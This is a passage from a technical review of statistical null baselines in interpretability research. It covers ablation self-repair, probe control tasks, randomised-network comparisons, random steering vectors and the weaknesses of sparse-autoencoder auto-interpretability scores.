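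*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same for single attention heads in several families of models. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. This self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes it added back more than the ablation removed. Possibly 30% of it came from rescaling, because removing a head tends to shorten the activation, and the model then amplifies what remains.

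More recent work suggests that much of this compensation is present before any ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers moved their activations in steps from the value for the original statement to the value for its opposite. They found that another component's contribution $E$ to the verdict followed roughly a straight line:

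$$E = a + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $a$ is a baseline, and $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal model, 0 at the halfway point and −1 at the opposite statement's value. Of 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call components with negative slopes counterweights. Many of them oppose the verdict in the normal model and oppose it less as the main signal weakens, so the verdict partly survives without any backup component switching on.

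*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found a similar effect when it removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The heads that normally suppress copied tokens gradually stopped doing so, while backup heads contributed more.

A component that fails an ablation test may therefore still matter, so using such components as nulls could fill the null set with real effects. In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, $\lambda$ depends on whether a neuron is set to zero, to its average or to its value on another text, and it also varies from one statement to the next. A study should at least ablate its nulls and candidates in the same way.

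The architecture guarantees some nulls. Information flows only forwards within a single pass through the model, so ablating a component can't change the activations of earlier layers or, in GPT-style models, of earlier tokens. If a study reports that an earlier component responded, its analysis contains an error. But these components can't respond by chance either, so they don't show how much an irrelevant later component would respond.

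### Networks with known circuits

Researchers can also build networks in which they know what every component does. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes Tracr, which converts human-readable programs into transformers. Any component that the program doesn't use is a null component by construction.

Tracr's networks look little like trained ones, so *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides more realistic networks trained to implement known circuits. The training makes a network's internal steps match a chosen algorithm and teaches the components outside the circuit not to affect the output. One network implements a version of indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Researchers had already studied the circuit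 for this task in GPT-2.

For SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial 100-dimensional activations, each a sum of about 20 of 3,200 known directions. Anyone who trains an SAE on this data can check which of its features match a known direction. The artificial features fire independently, unlike features in real networks, so the researchers also report tests on SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark with correlated features.

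Null pass rates from these networks probably don't carry over to trained language models. A component outside an InterpBench circuit has few other functions, whereas a language model component that is irrelevant to sentiment may process grammar or film titles, so ablating it may damage the output. The geometry also differs. A random direction's largest cosine with a true feature is typically about 0.35 in the artificial data, compared with about 0.1 for Gemma's dictionary. *A Practical Review* also warns that features and algorithms found in Tracr's networks may not generalise to naturally trained ones.

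Networks with known circuits are more useful for testing the nulls themselves. Researchers could run a whole pipeline on such a network, estimate the share of false discoveries from random directions or scrambled features, and compare it with the true share. This would be like testing proteomics software on a known mixture of proteins. If the estimate is badly wrong even on this network, the method deserves little trust on a language model. An accurate estimate would be weaker evidence in the method's favor, because a language model is a harder case.

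### What to match

A null component should match the candidate in every property that could raise the candidate's score even if the claimed effect were absent. As in the CRISPR screens, the intervention itself can raise the score, so the null intervention should disturb the activations as much as the candidate's does. For steering, the size of this disturbance depends on the vector's length. If the candidate is a feature, the null should also have a similar firing rate and similar activation sizes.

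Layer and token position matter because a network's behaviour varies with both. Patrawala and colleagues counted how often neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B added clearly opposing vectors. The count averaged 12.4 at line breaks and 7.6 at the word "sustainability", and it rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. If a study measured its candidates at line breaks and its nulls at ordinary words, the two could differ because of token position alone.

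Close matching is sometimes impossible. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated groups of attention heads linked to continuing repeated sequences, and compared the results with ablating random heads from the same layers. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers. Those layers didn't have enough other heads to form a separate control group, and ablating the controls also had sizeable effects.

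Researchers also need to try each null at as many settings as the component they are testing. Suppose a researcher tries a steering vector at 20 combinations of layer and strength and reports the best result. If a null has a 5% chance of passing at each combination and the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once. Testing each null at a single combination would measure the 5% rate instead of the 64% rate.

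Studies can also match nulls to candidates too closely. If researchers choose nulls that change sentiment as much as the candidates do, the nulls will have the effect they are supposed to lack.

### Why researchers should fix the nulls first

The choice of null can change the conclusion. In the earlier example, 150 of 1,000 features passed. If 1% of isotropic directions, 3% of scrambled features and 6% of matched features passed, the estimated share of false discoveries among the 150 would be 7%, 20% and 40%, respectively. Researchers who saw all three estimates could easily persuade themselves that the null with the lowest estimate was the fairest.

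*Null Controls* fixed its analysis plan before its first run with matched controls. In that run, 46% of the selected features and 7% of the controls passed the ablation test. After that run, the study changed several parts of its method, including how it identified a feature's concept, ablated features and matched controls. The pass rates became 45% and 0.5%. With $p_0 = 1$, the FDR formula gives a false share of about 15% before the changes and 1% after them. The study discloses the changes, and they may well have improved the test, but the 1% estimate no longer comes from a plan fixed in advance. The gap between features and controls is more secure because it was large in both runs.

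*Null Controls* also recommends stating what each kind of null preserves and destroys, and reporting the results for each kind separately, because a pooled rate could hide that the most realistic null often passes.

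## Do probes and steering vectors beat random baselines?

Steering vectors usually beat random vectors of the same length, often by a wide margin. Probes do less well against random baselines, because a probe that easily beats guessing may do no better on a trained network than on one with random weights. Both results depend on the choice of baseline. Several of the steering studies below tried only one or a few random vectors, too few to show how often a random vector would pass the same test.

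### Control tasks

Suppose a probe predicts parts of speech from a network's activations with 95% accuracy. The network may have computed each word's part of speech. But researchers train the probe too, so it could have learned from its training labels that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, and used the activations only to identify the words.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how well a probe can memorise by giving each distinct word a random label and keeping that label wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, the network can't have learned them, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

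For example, suppose a linear probe and a multilayer probe both reach 95% accuracy on real parts of speech. If the linear probe gets 65% on the control task, its selectivity is 30 points. If the multilayer probe gets 90%, its selectivity is only 5 points, so its 95% on the real task is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes for ELMo, an older language model, were not selective. They also found that probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at parts of speech, but probes on its second layer were much more selective.

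Each word has to keep its label. If every occurrence of "dog" had a fresh random label, probes would have nothing to memorise and would all fall to chance on new text, making the null too easy to beat. The shuffled Bitcoin prices had the same problem, because shuffling removed the slow trends that caused the false correlations.

A control task shows how much the probe can learn on its own, but not whether the information came from the network's training. To test that, researchers can run the same probe on untrained networks.

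### Probing a hundred randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared probes for three kinds of information against a random baseline. For each kind, it trained probes on every layer of a trained network and of 100 randomised copies. It then calculated each layer's p-value by ranking the layer's score against the scores of those copies.

| Information | Network | Do probes beat guessing? | Do they beat the randomised networks? |
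|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | BERT | Yes | No layer does |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Yes | Only the middle layers do |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Yes | The last layers do |

For sentiment, the researchers averaged BERT's activations within each of 1,000 sentences. Probes on every trained layer beat guessing by a large margin, but none could be statistically distinguished from probes on the randomised copies, whose activations still depend on the words in the text.

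Training may still have added something. The trained network's advantage grew steadily in the later layers, although it never became significant. Each probe had 768 inputs and only about 900 training sentences, so overfitting may have hidden a real difference. A larger sample might have shown a significant difference from the null in the later layers.

For parts of speech, accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only those layers beat the randomised copies, and by much less than they beat guessing.

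The experiment on places reproduced part of a well-known study that looked for a "world model" in language models. The randomised copies kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the later blocks. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates (an R² of about 0.45). After the random blocks, R² fell to about 0.38. R² was slightly higher with the trained blocks than with the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the randomised copies' scores. It was so many standard deviations because the randomised copies scored almost the same as each other. Chance is an implausible explanation for the difference, but the trained blocks didn't necessarily add much, since most of what the probe could read was already in the embeddings.

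### Why losing to a randomised network doesn't mean the information is absent

BERT's early layers did not beat the null for parts of speech, but a probe could still read parts of speech from them. *Dead Salmons* explains that much of this information is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The test shows only that the trained layers didn't make this information noticeably easier to read.

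No layer can hold more information about a sentence than the sentence itself does. A network can only rearrange that information, for instance so that a linear probe can pick it out. The useful measure is therefore the gap between the trained network's score and the randomised networks' scores. A probe only has to beat guessing to support the claim that "layer 3 encodes parts of speech", but to show that the network learned to work out parts of speech by layer 3, it must also score higher on the trained network than on the randomised ones.

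The network may still use the information even if a probe fails to beat the null. Testing this requires an intervention, such as Tigges and colleagues' ablation of the sentiment direction.

The number of randomised networks limits what these tests can find. With 100 of them, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. BERT has 12 layers, so Bonferroni's correction at the 5% level requires a p-value below 0.0042. No single layer could pass without at least 239 randomised networks. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, but with 100 networks and a 5% limit it could still report nothing if fewer than three layers beat every randomised copy.

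### What can a probe read that the text doesn't already give away?

Beating a randomised network may be too easy a test for some claims, because such a network extracts little information from text. Suppose we want to know whether a model writing a story has already planned what will happen next. A probe might predict the next event from the model's activations simply because the story so far makes that event likely, in which case any good reader could make the same prediction.

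*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 stories from four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. A language model divided the stories into events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. The researchers trained probes at the end of each event to predict the labels of later events. They compared these probes with predictors that used only a separate Google embedding model's representation of the text so far.

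The table gives the average precision for the next event, where 1 is perfect and "guessing" means giving every event the same score.

| Model | Guessing | Better of the two main text predictors | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma | 0.473 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

The probes predicted the next event better than both guessing and the text predictors in all four models, but the text predictors accounted for between 57% and 81% of the probes' advantage over guessing. The probes also beat guessing at least four events ahead in every model, and nine events ahead in Gemma, but they had no significant advantage over the text predictors beyond the next event. A study that compared its probes only with guessing could therefore have reported that Gemma plans nine events ahead.

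Jung and colleagues also ran into the limit on p-values. In a more detailed analysis, they made 1,300 comparisons with 10,000 random resamples each, so no p-value could be below about 0.0001. Their correction for multiple comparisons required the smallest p-value to be below 0.00004. They point out that no result could have been significant, however strong it was, so they don't treat the lack of significance as evidence against an effect.

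### Random vectors of the same length

The usual null for steering is a random vector of the same length as the real steering vector, added at the same layer and tokens.

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used this null to test vectors that switch a model's output from one language to another. For each layer, Srivastav found the direction that best separated English activations from Chinese ones, then moved the activations along it. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (Kirtane and Huang, 2026) used vectors to try to improve accuracy rather than change the output language. Kirtane and Huang gave Llama-3.1-8B maths problems in 12 languages after worked examples in English, and added a vector for the language of the problem. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) steered Gemma-2-9B towards explaining things by analogy. Another language model rated each answer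 from 1 to 5 for analogy quality, fluency and how well it followed the instruction, and Xu combined the three ratings into one score.

| Measure | No steering | Real vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Chinese characters, steering to Chinese | almost 0 | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| Share of Chinese characters, steering to English | 0.890 | 0.001 | 0.866 |
| Accuracy on maths problems | 61.01% | 65.87% | 62.43% |
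| Combined score for analogies | 3.22 | 3.94 | about 3.22 |

In Qwen 3.5-2B, the real language-switching vectors clearly beat the random ones, which barely changed the language while the real ones changed it almost completely. Srivastav reports that random vectors had more effect in some larger Qwen models, which drifted substantially towards English, though less than under the real vectors.

This may be because the models write in English by default. Few random disturbances will make a model write fluent Chinese, but one that disrupts how it selects a language could easily make it revert to English. When Srivastav ablated the language direction at the last layer of Qwen 3.5-2B instead of steering along it, the share of Chinese characters also fell, from 0.890 to 0.176.

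The drift may partly explain another of Srivastav's findings, that it is easier to steer towards English than away from it. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen, 82.5% of attempts to steer from Chinese to English succeeded without making the text repetitive, compared with 6.6% in the other direction. If random vectors also push this model towards English, some of that difference comes from the model's tendency to fall back on English rather than from the steering vector. To separate the two effects, we would need to know how often random vectors succeed at the same layers and strengths.

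In the maths study, the real vectors raised accuracy by 4.86 points and the random ones by 1.42, a difference of 3.44 points. The random gain was therefore about 29% of the real one, though it may be noise, because the percentages imply only 84 test problems per language. The real vectors' advantage is more consistent, since the real vector beat the average of three random ones in ten of the 12 languages, matched it in Spanish and did worse in Japanese.

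Kirtane and Huang also made the comparison fair by tuning the random vectors with the same search as the real ones. For each language, the search tried 96 combinations of layer, strength and token position on a separate set of problems and kept the best.

A second, more realistic null was to steer each language with another language's vector. These vectors come from the same fitting procedure and contain real linguistic information, but about the wrong language. Vectors from the most distant language gave an accuracy of 62.10%, about the same as random ones, while vectors from the closest language gave 63.59%. This suggests that the random vectors were not an unusually weak null in this case, and that most of the benefit comes from information about the right language.

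### How often does a random vector pass?

Averages like these don't show how many individual random vectors would have passed as findings, so they don't give a null acceptance rate. *GEMS* (Deng, 2026) reports enough detail to calculate one.

Deng's method adds three steering vectors to a model at once without changing the length of the activations. In Qwen3.5-4B, one set of three was meant to make a company's crisis statement more empathetic, accountable and concise. Another set represented three views of the trolley problem. For each vector, Deng listed the 50 tokens that it boosted most on three prompts. Deng then added all three vectors to the model and counted how many of 50 prompts showed a rise in the probability of those tokens. A vector with no consistent effect should raise it on about 25 prompts.

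Five of the six real vectors passed a significance test, with rises on 35 to 44 of the 50 prompts. Deng repeated the procedure with random vectors from three seeds, which gave 18 results. Deng counted 4 of the 18 as significant, a null acceptance rate of 22%. A valid 5% test would pass about one of the 18.

The number of significant results depends on the test. Deng marks five of the 18 with asterisks. An exact two-sided test on the published counts gives six, but three of those are falls in probability. A one-sided test gives four, and is more relevant because the claim is that a vector raises the probability of its tokens.

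If we put that rate into the earlier formula with $p_0 = 1$, we'd expect about 1.3 of the six real vectors to pass by chance. Five passed, so the estimated share of false discoveries is 27%, or 32% with the "+1". The estimate is very imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 18 runs from about 6% to 48%, which puts the share of false discoveries anywhere from 8% to 57%.

We get a better result for Deng's vectors by ranking them against the nulls instead of using the significance test. Four of the six real vectors raised the probability on more prompts than any of the 18 random results did. With the "+1", the estimated false share among those four is

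$$\frac{0 + 1}{18 + 1} \times \frac{6}{4} \approx 8\%$$

so a study with a 10% limit could report them. However, this treats the 18 random results as independent, and they came from only three seeds. If results from the same seed tend to rise and fall together, the study has closer to three nulls than 18.

The random vectors may also have been at a disadvantage, which would make the estimates above too low. Deng describes the procedure for random vectors as identical to that for real ones, but lists the random vectors' results under the real vectors' names. If Deng scored the random vectors on tokens chosen because the real vectors boosted them, the random vectors would pass less often than irrelevant vectors that had gone through the whole pipeline, including token selection.

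### Why more prompts don't help

Random vectors passed Deng's test so often because a random vector makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, and it probably does this in much the same way on similar prompts. All 50 trolley prompts were variants of a single scenario. With one seed, the random vectors raised the probability of the utilitarian tokens on 38 prompts, and with another, they lowered it on 45.

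The significance test treats these as 50 independent pieces of evidence, although they are 50 repeats of the same chance effect. Adding prompts would make the problem worse, because with enough of them almost any fixed vector would have a statistically significant effect on almost any list of tokens.

A test across prompts only checks whether a particular vector changes the output. To find out whether it changes the output more than an arbitrary vector would, we need to try many vectors. Counting prompts also ignores the size of the change. One of Deng's trolley vectors raised the probability of its tokens on 44 of 50 prompts, yet the tokens' average probability fell slightly.

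### One random vector or a hundred?

Jung and colleagues also turned one of their probes into a steering vector. They took the direction that best predicted whether the next event would be "social", meaning that it changes a relationship, and added it while OLMo wrote new stories. They generated 100 stories for each condition and compared them with 100 unsteered stories and 100 steered by one random vector of the same length.

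The table shows the change in the share of social events, in percentage points, at the two highest strengths.

| Vector | Against no steering | Against the random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Probe direction, strength 16 | +17.1 | +23.7 |
| Reversed probe direction, strength 16 | −24.4 | −17.8 |
| Random, strength 16 | −6.6 | |
| Probe direction, strength 32 | +26.1 | +33.9 |
| Reversed probe direction, strength 32 | −32.7 | −24.9 |
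| Random, strength 32 | −7.8 | |

The random vector had a significant effect at both strengths (p = 0.007 and p = 0.004), so it would have passed a test that only compared it with no steering. The probe direction still beat it by 18 to 34 points.

The random vector happened to reduce the share of social events, which made the probe direction look better and the reversed direction look worse. At strength 4, the probe direction raised the share by 5.9 points, which was not quite significant after correction (p = 0.055). Compared with the random vector, the rise was 8.6 points and significant (p = 0.002). A different random vector might have raised the share, and the probe direction might then have failed to beat it. Jung and colleagues warn that one random direction is a limited control and doesn't show how arbitrary directions behave in general.

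A single random vector gives almost no information about how much random vectors vary. If their effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, about the size of the one effect we have seen, only about one random vector in 200 would raise the share by at least 17.1 points. If the standard deviation is 13 points, about one in 11 would, and a single draw would still have an effect of 6.6 points or less in either direction 39% of the time. We can't tell from the data which standard deviation is closer to the truth. The effects may not be centred on zero either, since any disturbance might make a story less eventful.

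If we make no assumption about the shape of the distribution, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2 with one random vector and 1/4 with three. A researcher needs at least 19 random vectors to reach 0.05 for a single steering vector, and at least 399 when testing 20 steering vectors with Bonferroni's correction.

A comparison with one or a few random vectors can still be persuasive if random vectors could hardly produce the effect. Qwen 3.5-2B has 2,048-dimensional activations, so a random vector typically has only about 2% of its length along the language direction. It is hard to see how such a vector could raise the share of Chinese characters from almost zero to 99%. This argument depends on what we know about the geometry and the model's behaviour rather than on the one random result. It doesn't help with smaller effects on outcomes that many disturbances could influence, such as the accuracy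 of maths answers or the number of social events in a story.

A full null distribution needn't take much more compute than these studies already use. Jung and colleagues generated 2,400 stories for their main experiment. They could have tested the probe direction and 99 random vectors at one strength with 20 stories each, or 2,000 in total, plus 20 unsteered stories. Each vector's score would be noisier, with the standard error rising from about 2.4 points to 5.3, judging from their confidence intervals. But if the true effects of random vectors have a standard deviation of 7 points, the standard deviation of the measured effects would rise only from 7.4 points to 8.8. The p-value would remain valid as long as the probe direction was also scored on 20 stories. To show that a vector beats random ones, it is usually better to test more random vectors on fewer prompts each.

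Even a large set of random vectors wouldn't control for the fact that the probe direction was fitted to the event labels. To control for that, Jung and colleagues would need directions from probes trained on shuffled event labels.

### Why equal length isn't equal disturbance

Matching vectors on length is supposed to equalise the disturbance, but two of these studies suggest that it often doesn't.

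In a pilot before their main experiment, Jung and colleagues steered Gemma's stories at strengths 16 and 32. All 30 stories steered by the probe direction and all 30 steered by its reverse were broken and contained no events. The random vector of the same length broke none. In Xu's study, random vectors left Gemma's score at about 3.22 at every strength up to 2. The analogy vector improved the score at strength 1, but at 1.5 and above the output collapsed.

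The real vectors therefore disrupted the model more than random vectors of the same length, perhaps because the model is less sensitive to the low-variance directions that make up most of an isotropic random vector.

In the Gemma pilot, broken stories could have led to a false discovery. The reversed direction was supposed to reduce social events, and at strength 16 it reduced their share by 23.7 points because broken stories contain no events. The unreversed direction, which was supposed to increase social events, reduced their share by the same amount. The random vector left the stories intact, so a researcher who looked only at the scores for the reversed direction and the random vector would probably have reported a strong and specific effect.

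Srivastav found that, at high strength, a steering vector made Qwen 3.5-2B respond in Chinese to all 200 science questions, but none of the responses contained a valid answer. At moderate strength, 98% of the responses were in Chinese and 80.5% of the answers were correct, compared with 92% correct without steering. If we measured only the language, the high strength would look slightly better than the moderate one.

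### Comparing vectors at equal loss of fluency

A fairer comparison gives every vector the same allowance of damage instead of the same length:

1. Choose a measure of damage that doesn't depend on the claimed effect, such as the share of stories that are broken or the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the text, so higher is worse.
2. Fix an allowance in advance, for example a 10% rise in perplexity.
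3. Increase the strength of each vector, real or random, until it uses up the allowance.
4. Compare the effects on the behaviour at those strengths.

Random vectors will usually be longer than the real ones. Suppose an analogy vector reaches the allowance at length 5 and improves the analogy rating by 0.8 points, while random vectors reach it at about length 12. If 99 random vectors at that length improve the rating by at most 0.2 points, the analogy vector improves it more than equally damaging random vectors do. If several of them improve it by 0.8 points, the analogy vector may be no better than a random one.

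Researchers need to set the strengths precisely, because damage can rise steeply with strength. When Deng added three vectors to Qwen3.5-4B without any constraint on length, perplexity rose from 15 to 22 at strength 0.05, to 100 at 0.1 and to more than 9,000 at 0.2. A vector added at twice the strength of another could therefore do far more damage.

The right measure of damage depends on what the vector is supposed to do. Perplexity on English text would be a poor choice for a vector that switches the model to Chinese, because it would rise whenever the vector worked. Srivastav instead measures how repetitive the output is, and counts a response as a success only if it scores at least 0.8 for the target language and its repetition rate is below 0.5. Applying the same rule to random vectors would show how many of them switch the language without making the output too repetitive.

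Studies should also report a steering vector's intended effect separately from any damage it does to the output. Xu's combined score mixes analogy quality with fluency, so a vector could raise it by improving either. The analogy vector raised the analogy rating from 2.74 to 3.53 and fluency from 3.96 to 4.31. The rise in the analogy rating is the better evidence for the claim.

Srivastav also compared two methods of finding a language direction, matching them on the size of the change relative to the original activation. The direction that best separated the languages produced Chinese in 24.5% of cases, and the difference between average activations did so in 11.2%. Matching on size is fairer than using the same multiplier, since the two methods produce vectors of very different lengths. But changes of equal size can still do very different amounts of damage, as the Gemma pilot shows.

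Reversing the vector is a check that takes less compute. Jung and colleagues accepted an effect only if adding the vector raised the share of social events and reversing it lowered that share. The effect met this condition in OLMo at strengths 16 and 32 but never in Gemma, although probes predicted social events about equally well in both models. Xu similarly found that subtracting the analogy vector lowered the analogy rating from 3.22 to 2.41 on prompts that naturally invite analogies.

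This check catches vectors that merely break the model, since breaking it tends to move the score the same way whichever sign the vector has. It is less useful for catching random vectors that move the score by chance. If a random vector raises the share of social events by a few points, its reverse will often lower it by a similar amount, so the pair could pass. Measuring how often that happens would require testing a large set of random vectors, each in both directions.

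## Do sparse autoencoder features and their automatic explanations beat random baselines?

Sparse autoencoder features from trained networks usually beat random baselines, but often by much less than one would expect from their scores. There can be tens of thousands of features, too many to read by hand, so researchers often rely on an auto-interpretability score. A language model writes an explanation of each feature, and the score measures how well that explanation predicts where the feature fires. Features from networks with random weights can score as well as features from trained ones, mainly because many of the features from random networks respond to a single word and are easy to explain.

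### The first check on random weights

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained an SAE with 4,096 features on a small one-layer language model in an early SAE study, *Towards Monosemanticity*. For a random baseline, they shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices and trained another SAE on the shuffled model.

Claude read some text on which a feature fired and wrote an explanation of the feature. In a separate conversation, Claude used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on new text. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the trained model's.

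To find out why, Bricken and colleagues separated out the single-token features, those whose activation peaked on the same token in all 20 of their strongest examples. The shuffled model had more of these features, for tokens such as "span" and "file", and they responded less to other tokens. Among the remaining features, those from the trained model scored higher, while those from the shuffled model scored about as badly as individual neurons.

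Two other tests favoured the trained model. A researcher who didn't know which model each feature came from rated the trained model's features as more interpretable. Claude also used the explanations to guess which tokens each feature made more likely to come next. The median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's features and 50%, which is chance level, for the shuffled model's. The second result is unsurprising, because random weights can't have learned to use a feature sensibly. But it shows that testing a feature's effect on the output can distinguish the two models even when testing where the feature fires can't.

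### Trained and randomised Pythia models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs at many layers of the trained model and four altered versions of it.

| Version | What they changed |
|---|---|
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Drew every weight at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
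| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Did the same, but kept the trained input embeddings and output weights |
| Step 0 | Used the model's original random weights from before training |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights, but gave each token a fresh random embedding every time it appeared |

They sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored them with a test called fuzzing. Llama 3.1 70B first wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a snippet were the ones on which the feature fired. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly highlighted snippet above an incorrectly highlighted one, so guessing gives 0.5.

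In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The randomised versions did worse than the trained ones in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. On most other standard SAE measures, such as reconstruction accuracy, the randomised versions were also closer to the trained model than to the noise control.

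Heap and colleagues' results mostly agree with Bricken's. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken's study as one in which the scores separated trained from random models, but the trained model scored higher only after the single-token features had been set aside.

Random weights can preserve word features because of how text reaches the network. Suppose that a token's embedding is a sum of a few active features, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

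$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The feature directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few features are active. An SAE can therefore find features for particular words in a layer that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues suggest, based on experiments with toy data, that random layers may even make their input look sparser, but they add that this may not happen with other kinds of data. An earlier study of board-game models found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

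### Is the score at fault?

Defenders of SAEs replied that random networks score well only because single-token features are easy to explain. On this view, Heap and colleagues found a weakness in the score, and the features of trained networks may still be better.

Their own data support much of this. They published nine randomly sampled features from the randomised versions of the largest model, three for each kind of randomisation. For each feature, the three strongest examples all had the same active token: "trainers", "papers", "Fest", "lat", "small", "tasks", "Pul", "Stark" or "Christian".

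A larger comparison used token entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens and is zero for a feature that fires on only one token. Features from the randomised networks tended to have low entropy at every layer, while the entropy of the trained network's features rose in later layers. In the randomised networks, features with higher entropy tended to have worse scores. Only the trained network had features with both high entropy and high scores, which fired on many different tokens in a pattern that the explanation captured.

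The reply is right about why the randomised networks score so well. But it doesn't justify studies that used high average scores as evidence of what a network had learned, because a trained network can get the same average from the same kind of word detectors.

Heap and colleagues published detailed results for 16 features from the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, two from each of eight layers. The four features from the two earliest layers had an average score of 0.94 and an average entropy of 0.10, while the four from the two latest layers had averages of 0.71 and 0.52. This sample is tiny, but it suggests that a researcher who kept only the best-scoring features would mostly keep early-layer features for single words.

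A low score can also come from a bad explanation of a good feature. One late-layer feature fired on the company name Procter & Gamble, but Llama described it as short fragments of words, often function words, and it scored only 0.71. The explanations of random features could be just as poor. In a fully re-randomised network, one feature fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but Llama explained it as representing people or entities with authority over something.

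The features of a randomised network are therefore an awkward null. If the claim is only that a feature fires on the word "tasks", it is true even in a randomised network, so the feature isn't a false discovery. The feature is a false discovery only if the claim is that training produced it or that the network uses it. For these stronger claims, researchers could match trained and random features on token entropy and compare their scores at each level. We'd expect little difference at low entropy, but Heap and colleagues' results suggest that the trained network's features would score clearly higher at high entropy. Entropy alone can't replace the score, since the features of the noise control had consistently high entropy and explained nothing.

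Heap and colleagues report curves and averages rather than how many features exceeded a cut-off, so their results don't give a null acceptance rate. They repeated the experiment with several random seeds only for the smallest model.

### SAEs with random parts

Another way to build a baseline is to keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the feature directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs under three restrictions:

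- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions stayed at random values while the encoder trained normally.
- With a frozen encoder, each feature's input weights stayed random, while its activation threshold and the decoder trained normally.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each feature direction could move, but its cosine with its random starting direction had to stay at or above 0.8.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on several tests. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies them. Causal editing attempts to change one fact in the model's output about a subject without changing others, for example so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

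In the headline comparisons, the baselines scored about as well as fully trained SAEs: 0.87 compared with 0.90 on auto-interpretability, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on causal editing. These scores don't all come from the same baseline, since the 0.69 is for the frozen decoder and the 0.73 is for the soft-frozen one. The table shows average results for one kind of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

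| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-drawn | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

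No single baseline matches the fully trained SAE on every measure. The scores should also be compared with chance. Guessing would score 0.50 on sparse probing, and measured from there, the better frozen decoder keeps about 87% of the trained SAE's advantage and the frozen encoder keeps about 62%.

The causal editing score is the average of two scores, one for changing the target fact and one for leaving the other facts unchanged. An edit that did nothing would get full credit only for the second, so it would score about 0.5. The frozen decoders' gain over 0.5 is only about a quarter of the trained SAE's.

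This also makes some of the comparisons uninformative. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing. One frozen SAE for Llama explained none of the variance in the activations and still scored 0.485. The baselines come close to the trained SAEs here because the trained SAEs barely beat doing nothing, so these results can't show whether the baselines are as good as trained SAEs.

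### Is a partly trained SAE a null?

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE overall, and it also has the most freedom to learn of the baselines. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can also reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In Gemma's activation space, a random direction typically has a cosine of only 0.02 with a given feature. A soft-frozen direction could therefore point substantially towards a particular true feature, although it still has almost no chance of closely matching it.

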